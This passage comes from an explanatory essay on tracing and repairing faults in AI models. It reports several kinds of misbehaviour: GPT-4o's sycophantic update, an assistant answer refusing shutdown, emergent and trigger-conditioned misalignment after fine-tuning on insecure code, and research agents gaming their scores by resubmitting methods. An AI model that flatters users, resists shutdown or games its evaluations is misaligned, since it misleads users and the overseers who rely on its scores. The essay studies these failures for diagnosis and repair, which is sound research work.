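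| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Prompt line limiting the length of text | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Only the first two changes overlapped in time, and the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. As a result, different users ran into different faults in different weeks. Together, their reports looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic could not tell them apart from the usual variation in feedback.

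InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her audit showed that the complaints had a basis, but it could not easily separate the causes, because either a lower effort setting or missing reasoning could lead a model to edit code too soon.

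The bug came from an attempt to save time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's written reasoning in the conversation so the model can use it in later turns. When a user returned to an idle session, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, and the model continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices.

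Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the bug. Many of them used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic later gave it to two of its models, along with related code for context, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not. Finding it didn't require understanding a neural network, because the mistake was in ordinary software that a person or a model could read.

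The prompt line was harder to judge. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the new line had caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it.

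A drop of this size is easy to miss. If a prompt change affects the result on 10% of tasks, as in the earlier paired test, an engineer would need about 870 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. But running more evaluations also raises the chance that one of them shows a drop by luck, and Anthropic gives neither the number of evaluations nor a margin of error. Luck is less likely because both models' scores dropped, though both were tested on the same evaluation. Removing the line was sensible even on doubtful evidence, since a short instruction about length is easy to do without.

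Anthropic also reports that the line caused damage in combination with other prompt changes. The ablation therefore measured the line's effect in that particular prompt, and the effect might differ in another. As further support for the diagnosis, InfoQ cites a user who got better results from a script that countered the brevity instructions. But the script was written to prevent five kinds of mistake, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered.

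### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a fault in the company's models back to training. The models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1 and users complained that the model was oddly familiar in tone. A researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal habits. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

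The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked for where it was concentrated. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin".

If 100,000 responses contained 1,000 mentions, the Nerdy personality would account for 2,500 of the responses and 667 of the mentions, or about 26.7 mentions per hundred responses. The other 97,500 responses would contain 333 mentions, or about 0.34 per hundred. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent under the Nerdy personality as elsewhere.

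The system prompt for the nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference. People who choose that personality might also ask more questions about fantasy games. But neither explains well why the habit kept growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

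Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks simply invited talk of goblins. The answers could still differ in other ways. One with a goblin in it is probably more playful overall, and playfulness was what the reward was meant to encourage. To separate the two, OpenAI could have replaced the word "goblin" in each answer and scored it again, but its account describes no such test. Either way, training with this reward would make goblins more common. The difference matters for the repair, since a reward for playfulness in general could produce other verbal habits after the goblins had gone. OpenAI did find several more, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

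The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the mentions came from other responses. OpenAI tracked the habit during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. One would expect this if the habit had spread to responses without the prompt, because training changes weights that the model uses in every conversation. But both rates could also have risen because of a common cause, so the result supports the explanation without proving it.

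The reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, and developers then used some of those answers for fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned the creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

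OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. For Codex, the company added a prompt line discouraging mentions of goblins, which suppressed the habit but left its cause in the weights. The most direct test of this explanation would be to train the same model without the reward and see whether the habit still appeared. OpenAI reports no such experiment, so its case rests on several pieces of evidence that are consistent with one another.

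### Linking an output to training examples

OpenAI could search its data for the word "goblin", but most faults have no such marker. If a model gives bad medical advice, the training examples responsible may not share any distinctive words with that advice. Influence functions are a more general way to look for those examples. They estimate how a model's loss on a piece of text would change if developers removed one training example and retrained the model.

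The formula for the influence of a training example z on an output q is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

∇L(z), the gradient of the loss on the training example z, lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased. ∇L(q) is the same list for the output q. H describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights, and so how far the weights would move if one example were removed. A positive result means the example made the output more probable. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the loss on q after removing z.

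For example, suppose a model with one weight, w, learns from 100 numbers that average 5, and its loss on a number x is ½(w − x)². Training sets w to 5, and the curvature H is 1. One training number is 15, so its gradient is 5 − 15 = −10. For an output of 7, the gradient is 5 − 7 = −2. The influence is (−2) × 1 × (−10) = 20, which predicts that removing the 15 would raise the loss on the 7 by 20/100 = 0.20. Retraining on the other 99 numbers gives w = 4.899 and raises the loss on the 7 by 0.207.

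The estimate is good here because the loss is a simple curve and training reached its lowest point. Large networks rarely meet either condition. H is also far too large to calculate for such networks, with about 10²¹ entries for a model with 32 billion weights. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation that made the method practical for a model with 52 billion parameters. They looked for the training passages that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In a small model, the top passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, while in the large one, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer named Hal asks the crew to stay.

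It's hard to know whether the story caused the answer. Grosse and colleagues could search only part of the training data, and they warned that in neural networks, influence functions are a poor match for the results of retraining. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) later reported that the method did badly in most of the settings tested.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on small models whose training data they controlled. For each of several grammatical patterns and facts, they trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences containing that pattern or fact. They then chose test questions that only the first model got right, and checked whether influence functions could find the sentences withheld from the second.

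The method's success rate depended heavily on the pattern. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the right pattern. For reflexive words such as "himself", only 30% did, while an ordinary text search found relevant sentences every time. For facts, the method's success rate was at most 35%, though many of the other sentences were still somewhat relevant. For a question about Paris and France, for example, it often returned sentences that mentioned only one of them.

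An engineer should also expect worse figures than these, because Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by comparing a correct test sentence with an incorrect one. Someone investigating a real fault may not know the correct answer, and the comparison was essential for two of the four grammatical patterns.

Even removing data directly did not always identify the source of a fact. After the researchers removed every Wikipedia sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned one half, accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model had evidently learned much of what it needed elsewhere. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) raises a related problem, that influence functions may miss a group of sentences that matter together but can each replace the others. An influence score is best used to choose which data to remove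 in a retraining experiment, and a plain text search is often a good place to start.

### Assigning blame in a failed agent run

Many systems now consist of several agents that plan, search the web, write code and check one another's work. When such a system gives a wrong answer, engineers want to know which agent went wrong and at which step. The agents write to one another in ordinary language, so people can read the log of a failed run, but this takes time. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

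Zhang and colleagues defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, and asked language models to find it. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time, but no method identified the exact step more than 14.2% of the time. In the shorter logs, a random guess at the step would be right about 19% of the time, and GPT-4o did worse than that when given the whole log at once.

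Newer models do considerably better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave logs from the same collection to five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the shorter runs and 25% to 39% of the longer ones, which averaged 29 steps. They named the right agent in 57% to 82% of runs. On the longer runs, the best small open model listed for comparison found the right step just 11% of the time, though Zheng and colleagues consider the commercial models only modestly better. The percentages imply that the test included just 28 long runs, too few to rank the commercial models reliably.

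Recording each agent's inputs as well as its outputs also helps. Suppose a log shows an agent giving the wrong price for a flight. Without the input, an engineer can't tell whether the agent misread a web page or received the wrong price from another agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with both inputs and outputs recorded. An agent that could search these full records found the faulty step 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it saw only the outputs. Restarting the system from suspected steps and testing alternatives raised the score to 33%.

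Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the cause. If one agent invents a figure and a checking agent fails to notice it two steps later, the first agent is at fault under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker missed the error. An engineer might reasonably repair either one. Current tools are more useful for finding patterns over many failures than for settling a single case. In Zhang and colleagues' study, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall, although they were often wrong about individual runs.

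### What teams record, and which causes they can find

Each of these investigations depended on existing records. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked 37 practitioners in seven focus groups what they record about learned systems in everyday use. The participants worked in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail, mostly on models that make predictions from customer data.

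In six of the seven groups, teams tracked statistics on their model's predictions, such as how often it raised an alarm. These figures show that something has changed but rarely where. In four groups, teams also split them by country, type of customer or a similar category, as OpenAI did with its personalities. One team saw predictions shift for every customer segment at once and suspected an internal fault, which turned out to be an outage in a system that supplied its data.

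Tracing a fault back to its source was mostly manual work. Only two groups described having a map of how data moved from its source to the model, and one participant spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a fault to a configuration change. At another company, a faulty filter removed a quarter of the data for months before anyone noticed. Teams usually recorded which versions of their code and settings were in use, but Leest and colleagues found that they did not connect those records to their alarms. When a number jumped, someone had to search by hand for a change made at the same time. Linking the two would be an easy improvement, and it would have suited the Claude Code case because every cause there had a known date.

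The faults that people have traced from outside came from training data, rewards, prompts, settings or ordinary software. People had made or chosen all of these, so they could inspect them, change them back and see whether the fault went away. The office worker's trouble with several meetings may have no such source. She can use her paired emails to show that a second meeting triggers the error, and a different model may make the error less often. If she finds no faulty prompt line, recent change or identifiable group of training examples behind it, she can use these methods to describe precisely when the model fails, but not to explain how it picks the wrong sentence.

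## Repairing behaviour without knowing its cause

The office worker has found that her model often takes the wrong date from emails that mention several meetings. She can try to stop the errors without knowing how the model chooses a date. She can change the prompt or check the answers before using them. A developer with access to the weights can also retrain the model or edit the weights directly.

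| Repair | What it changes | What it leaves in place | How far the effect spreads | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the system prompt | The text the model receives | All the weights | Every conversation that uses the prompt | Delete the line |
| Filter on outputs | What reaches the user | The model and its errors | Every answer that matches the filter's rule, right or wrong | Switch it off |
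| Fine-tuning on corrected examples | Many of the weights | Possibly the old behaviour, in situations unlike the examples | Potentially every use of the model | Go back to a saved copy of the weights |
| Editing a stored fact | A small part of the weights | Often, related facts that should change too | Ideally one fact and what follows from it | Go back to a saved copy of the weights |

A prompt line is the easiest of these to try. She could add "List every meeting in the email before you choose one", but the line would also apply to emails that mention only one meeting, where it might cause new errors. The tendency to pick the wrong sentence would remain, just as OpenAI's line about goblins left the habit in Codex's weights. Engineers call such a repair a patch because it suppresses an unwanted behaviour without removing its cause.

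A filter can only catch errors that its rule describes. A program that rejects any date that isn't in the email would catch invented dates but let through a real date for the wrong meeting. She would do better to have a person check every answer about an email with several meetings. Based on her earlier figures, checking those 30 of 200 answers would catch 9 of the 12 errors.

Fine-tuning can change the tendency itself, but the developer doesn't choose what the model learns from the corrected examples. If the right date comes last in most of the example emails, the model can lower its loss either by reading more carefully or by always taking the last date. Only tests on emails where these two strategies give different answers would show which one it learned.

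### Why patches pile up

In 2015 Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up a problem with maintaining learned systems as "changing anything changes everything". A learned system combines all its inputs, so a change to one can alter the effect of the others. The researchers also applied the principle to training settings and the choice of data. It fits prompts too, since a language model reads all the lines together.

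A prompt with 40 lines has 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of lines that could interfere with each other. If one pair in a hundred does interfere, the prompt has about eight conflicts. To test one pair, a developer has to compare four versions of the prompt: one with both lines, one with neither, and one with each line alone. Some faults occur only when three or more lines interact, and 40 lines can form 9,880 groups of three.

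When two patches to a prompt conflict, the developer sees a new fault with no obvious cause, and the quickest fix is usually to add another line. If the prompt already has 40 lines, the new one creates 40 more pairs that could conflict. Developers can limit this growth by saving the failed examples that led to each patch. After a model update, they can remove a patch and rerun its examples to see whether the model still fails without it.

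### Three good changes and a bad update

Changes to training can also interact, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small changes separately and then combines them in one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

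The combined model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Each change had looked good individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the launch process had no evaluation for it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results,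 and it launched the model because users liked it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a more sycophantic model can do better in both training and the test. The expert testers' doubts were valuable partly because they did not come from those ratings.

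OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old version is a good repair when the cause is unknown because it removes every change that could be responsible, though it also removes any improvements that came with them.

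*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI blamed the combination of changes but described no experiment that separated their effects. With only three changes, testing every combination would have meant training and comparing eight versions of the model.

### Insecure code and unrelated harm

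Fine-tuning can have surprising side effects. In an experiment published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Its answers sometimes included praise for Nazis, dangerous medical advice or statements that it wanted to harm people, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. They called this emergent misalignment.

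The usual figure for the effect, about 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two control experiments. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause misalignment. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose, such as a security class, did not appear misaligned either. The flaws in the code therefore could not explain the misalignment by themselves, and the apparent purpose of writing it had to matter.

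Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, and had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so in both training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, so a developer who tests a recipe on a small model may not see the problem. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 open models worse, partly because it is closer in subject to the test questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also found the effect outside programming. Its models gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after training on medical data, 34.5% on financial data and 27.3% on sports data.

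In the large models, misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task, so Schreiber and Goldstein could repair a model by going back to a copy saved earlier in training. They chose the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. Across the seven runs with misalignment, these copies had learned an average of 93% of the task. The repair worked less well for medical advice, where no copy both avoided misalignment and had learned at least 90% of the task.

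Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that other common repairs can hide the behaviour instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answers to the same questions as Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code.

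Another model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. It never gave a misaligned answer to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but did so 8.7% of the time when the road trip was changed to a fishing trip. A model trained on the insecure code and then on 10,000 good answers still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code. A developer who tested any of these models only with ordinary questions would have concluded that the repair had worked.

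### Inoculation prompting

Betley and colleagues' educational control suggests another repair. If a stated reason for the insecure code prevents the wider harm, a developer who has to train on flawed data could supply a reason in the prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested a blunt version of this idea in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They put a request for the unwanted behaviour in a system prompt during training, and removed that prompt when they tested the model.

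In a simple demonstration, researchers trained a small Qwen model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With the line "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompts, the model learned to use capitals but not Spanish. When tested on other questions with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise.", it gave 75% of its answers in English and in capitals, compared with 2% after ordinary training. The share was 35% without "Be concise", so the result depended a good deal on the wording of the test prompt.

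Inoculating the model with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code. It also worked with two other kinds of training data, one of which only expressed unpopular tastes in art and music. Inoculation limited how much the bad behaviour spread to other subjects, but the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

Tan and colleagues argue that the line works by making the training examples less surprising. If a model gives the first word of a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, the loss on that word is 4.6, and training pushes the weights towards Spanish. If adding "You always speak in Spanish" raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69, and training pushes the weights much less.

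*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the effect as "explaining away", and measures how much of the training signal the prompt accounts for:

A = log P(answer | prompt with the line) − log P(answer | neutral prompt).

In the Spanish example, A is log 0.5 − log 0.01, or about 3.9, which equals the fall in the loss. The two accounts are worded differently, but both predict that a line will work better the more it raises the probability of the unwanted behaviour.

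Good evidence supports this prediction. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo line that closely resembled a successful one but did not mention errors in the code, and it failed to prevent misalignment. They also taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, after which the line "You are Bob" inoculated it against Spanish. A matching experiment with Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a study by Wichers and colleagues in which lines that produced the behaviour more strongly also inoculated better. *Inoculation Adapters* also reports that many of the lines it tested failed to produce the harmful behaviour before training, perhaps because the model refused.

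A rival explanation is that the model does learn the unwanted behaviour but connects it to the line in the prompt. Removing the line would then hide the behaviour, much as ordinary questions hid the effect of the poisonous fish recipes. If so, similar prompts should bring it back, and they often do. Tan and colleagues gave a model trained on the educational examples the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", and some of its answers to unrelated questions became misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers with the same prompt, so the trained model was not just following an instruction.

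Dubiński and colleagues found that even prompts that meant the opposite of the inoculation line could trigger misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem when the inoculation uses an invented word. The misalignment score rose from 0.21 with an ordinary prompt to 0.51 with a prompt containing the word, and often rose even when the prompt negated the instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that similarity in the model's internal state is a better predictor than similarity in wording of which prompts bring the behaviour back, though the evidence is only correlational.

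Both accounts are probably partly right. The line reduces how much the model changes in general, but some of what it still learns depends on the line or something like it. Inoculation can therefore be worth using, as Anthropic has when training its own models, but developers need to test the result with prompts that resemble the line. Dubiński and colleagues found less hidden misalignment when the model itself wrote the training answers or the answers included written reasoning, but neither change eliminated it.

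Researchers have also tried to repair this side effect with more training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a method that restores the inoculation line and trains the model to answer as it would without that line. This too could have side effects, since other work has found that consistency training can strengthen a model's existing misaligned tendencies.

### Editing a single fact

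Editing a stored fact looks like the most precise repair. If a company moves its headquarters from Paris to Lisbon, a developer can use an editing method to calculate a small change to the model's weights that makes "Lisbon" the most probable answer to questions about the headquarters. The method is designed to leave other answers unchanged.

After the edit, however, the model should also change its answers about facts that follow from the new one, such as the headquarters' country and time zone, but not about unrelated facts, such as the company's founder. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. In 2023 Cohen and colleagues built a large test of them and found that the editing methods of the time often changed the stated fact but not the facts that followed from it. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights, perhaps because the model could then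 use it like any other information in the text.

Later work raised doubts about whether the edits had worked even for the stated fact. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found much lower success when models had to write the whole answer themselves. Many earlier tests had given the model the correct preceding words before scoring each word, so an early mistake could not affect the rest of the answer. Performance also collapsed after a long series of edits to the same model. Putting the company's new address in the prompt, or in a document the model can look up, is usually safer, and the developer can update it when the company next moves.

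### Repair by automated search

Because a repair can fail in many ways, developers have to try many repairs and test each one. AI agents can now do much of this work. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton 2026) introduced an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and other faults through automatic fine-tuning. A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner 2026), followed in August.

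The agents worked on ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They repaired small models, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring.

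A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model scores 60% on a benchmark before the repair and 80% after it, the method has achieved (80 − 60)/(100 − 60), or half, of the possible improvement. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the program combined the shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of only 0.4.

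The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. Anthropic reports that the best method for deception closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck inflates it, as it does in any search for a high-scoring prompt.

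Chen and colleagues tested the repairs beyond their targets. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the leading method for each fault beat the original model in all ten cases. In Petri, an auditing tool designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, the repaired models also did better on almost every fault. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement did not carry over when agents optimised for just one benchmark, so the variety of tests mattered.

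The tests for side effects were much narrower, covering general knowledge, school maths and following instructions. They could miss a large loss in another ability. They could also miss a small loss in the abilities they covered, because a method failed only if a drop was statistically significant. The main experiments also repaired one fault at a time, although Chen and colleagues warn that repairing one can worsen another.

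They addressed this interaction in further runs that tried to repair all ten faults together. In one, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and rejected any repair that made one of the faults significantly worse. After about 60 hours, it had found roughly 2,400 training examples that together raised the model's alignment score on Petri to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This is good evidence that a search can manage interactions among the faults it measures.

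The agents did not need a new theory of what caused the faults. Most of their methods adapted published ones, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The methods grew more complicated during each search, as a prompt does when people keep adding fixes to it. Later methods scored higher, but within the same stage of a search, more complicated methods had little or no advantage.

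Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers excluded all 39, but they note that an agent that pursued high scores more persistently might be harder to catch.

A search also needs a measure of the fault. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so an automated search would have had no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when people cannot easily check automated research, it may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers may then be confident in a model that is still misaligned.

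Important faults can escape the available tests, as Anthropic found when it investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It could not find a single root cause. The biased reasoning it identified had become less common in newer models, and it suspects changes in training were responsible. Its audits before release had not revealed how serious the problem was, and it added tests specifically for that behaviour only afterwards.

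## How much testing can establish

Suppose the office worker has repaired her prompt, and the model now gets the dates right in all 200 new emails she tests. It may still make mistakes, but even without knowing the mechanism, she can calculate how high its error rate could plausibly be. The calculation depends on how many emails she tested and how she chose them.

### The rule of three

If the model gets each email wrong with probability p, and errors on different emails are independent, the chance of no errors in n emails is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows. It reaches 5% when

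(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 200 clean tests, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/200, or 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. If one of those tests finds an error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and making the same claim takes roughly 47,000 tests in total, with no second error.

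The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such test runs would be clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what she had reason to believe before the test.

The bound also requires independent tests and a random sample of the emails she will use the model on. If calendar software wrote all 30,000 emails from 100 templates, she has closer to 100 independent tests. Running one email 30,000 times would measure only the error rate on that email. If all her test emails are in English, the bound doesn't apply to German ones.

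### Why very high reliability is out of reach

For some software, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too high. Civil aviation often requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

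By the rule of three, it takes three billion hours of operation without a failure to show this. In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. These figures assume that the system has the same small chance of failing on every input.

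Engineers have tried to claim more than their tests directly support by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

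One way to make software more reliable is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the answer most of them give. Littlewood and Strigini object that the versions will tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. The same problem arises when one language model checks another. If each model gets 1% of emails wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01% of emails. But if all the errors fall on the hardest tenth of emails, each model is wrong on 10% of those. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, both are then wrong on 0.1% of all emails, ten times as many.

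Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for someone with no other evidence, a program that has run for t hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. An observer can be confident of a million hours after a thousand-hour test only if she had strong grounds for confidence beforehand. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing.

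These calculations treat the program as a black box, so they apply equally to a learned system. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that testers can run much faster than users do. If a system receives one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to process it, the expected wait for a failure drops to 16 days. The office worker's model has this advantage, since it can process a year's emails in an afternoon. But someone has to supply the right answers, and at one minute per email, 30,000 emails would take 500 hours.

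### Errors over many steps

Small error rates compound over the steps of a long task. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to plan a conference, gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake. If the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 90%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks in ten and gets 10% of steps wrong on the rest. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes about 90% of tasks because its errors are concentrated in a few of them. An agent that notices and repairs nine errors in ten would also complete far more than 37% of tasks. On the other hand, a step that is easy in a separate test may be harder after 90 others, when the prompt is full of earlier work.

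Testing complete tasks avoids the assumption that steps are independent. After 29 runs without a failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate for the whole task is below 10%. The 29 tasks still have to be independent of one another and a random sample of the tasks the agent will get.

### Conformal prediction

So far the office worker has measured how often the model is wrong overall, which doesn't tell her which answers to doubt. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, large enough to contain the right one at a rate she chooses. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, treats the model as a black box. To contain the right date 90% of the time, she would proceed as follows:

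1. **Hold out data.** She sets aside 199 emails whose dates she knows and that played no part in writing the prompt.
2. **Score the errors.** She runs each email 20 times and gives it a score of 1 minus the share of runs that produced the right date. If 18 of the 20 runs were right, the score is 0.1.
3. **Take a quantile.** She sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes number (199 + 1) × 0.9 = 180 as her threshold. (With other numbers, she would round up.) Suppose it is 0.85.
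4. **Output a set.** For a new email, she again runs the model 20 times and keeps every date with a score of at most 0.85, which means every date that came up in at least three runs.

She will usually get one date from an email about one meeting and may get both from an email about two, so she can use the size of the set to decide which emails to check more closely.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. The 199 scores, together with the score that the right date gets on the new email, make 200. If the new email is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks. The chance that its rank is between 1 and 180 is 180/200, or 90%, and in those cases the set contains the right date. Ties can only raise this figure. Even a poor model gets 90% coverage, but only by producing sets too large to be useful.

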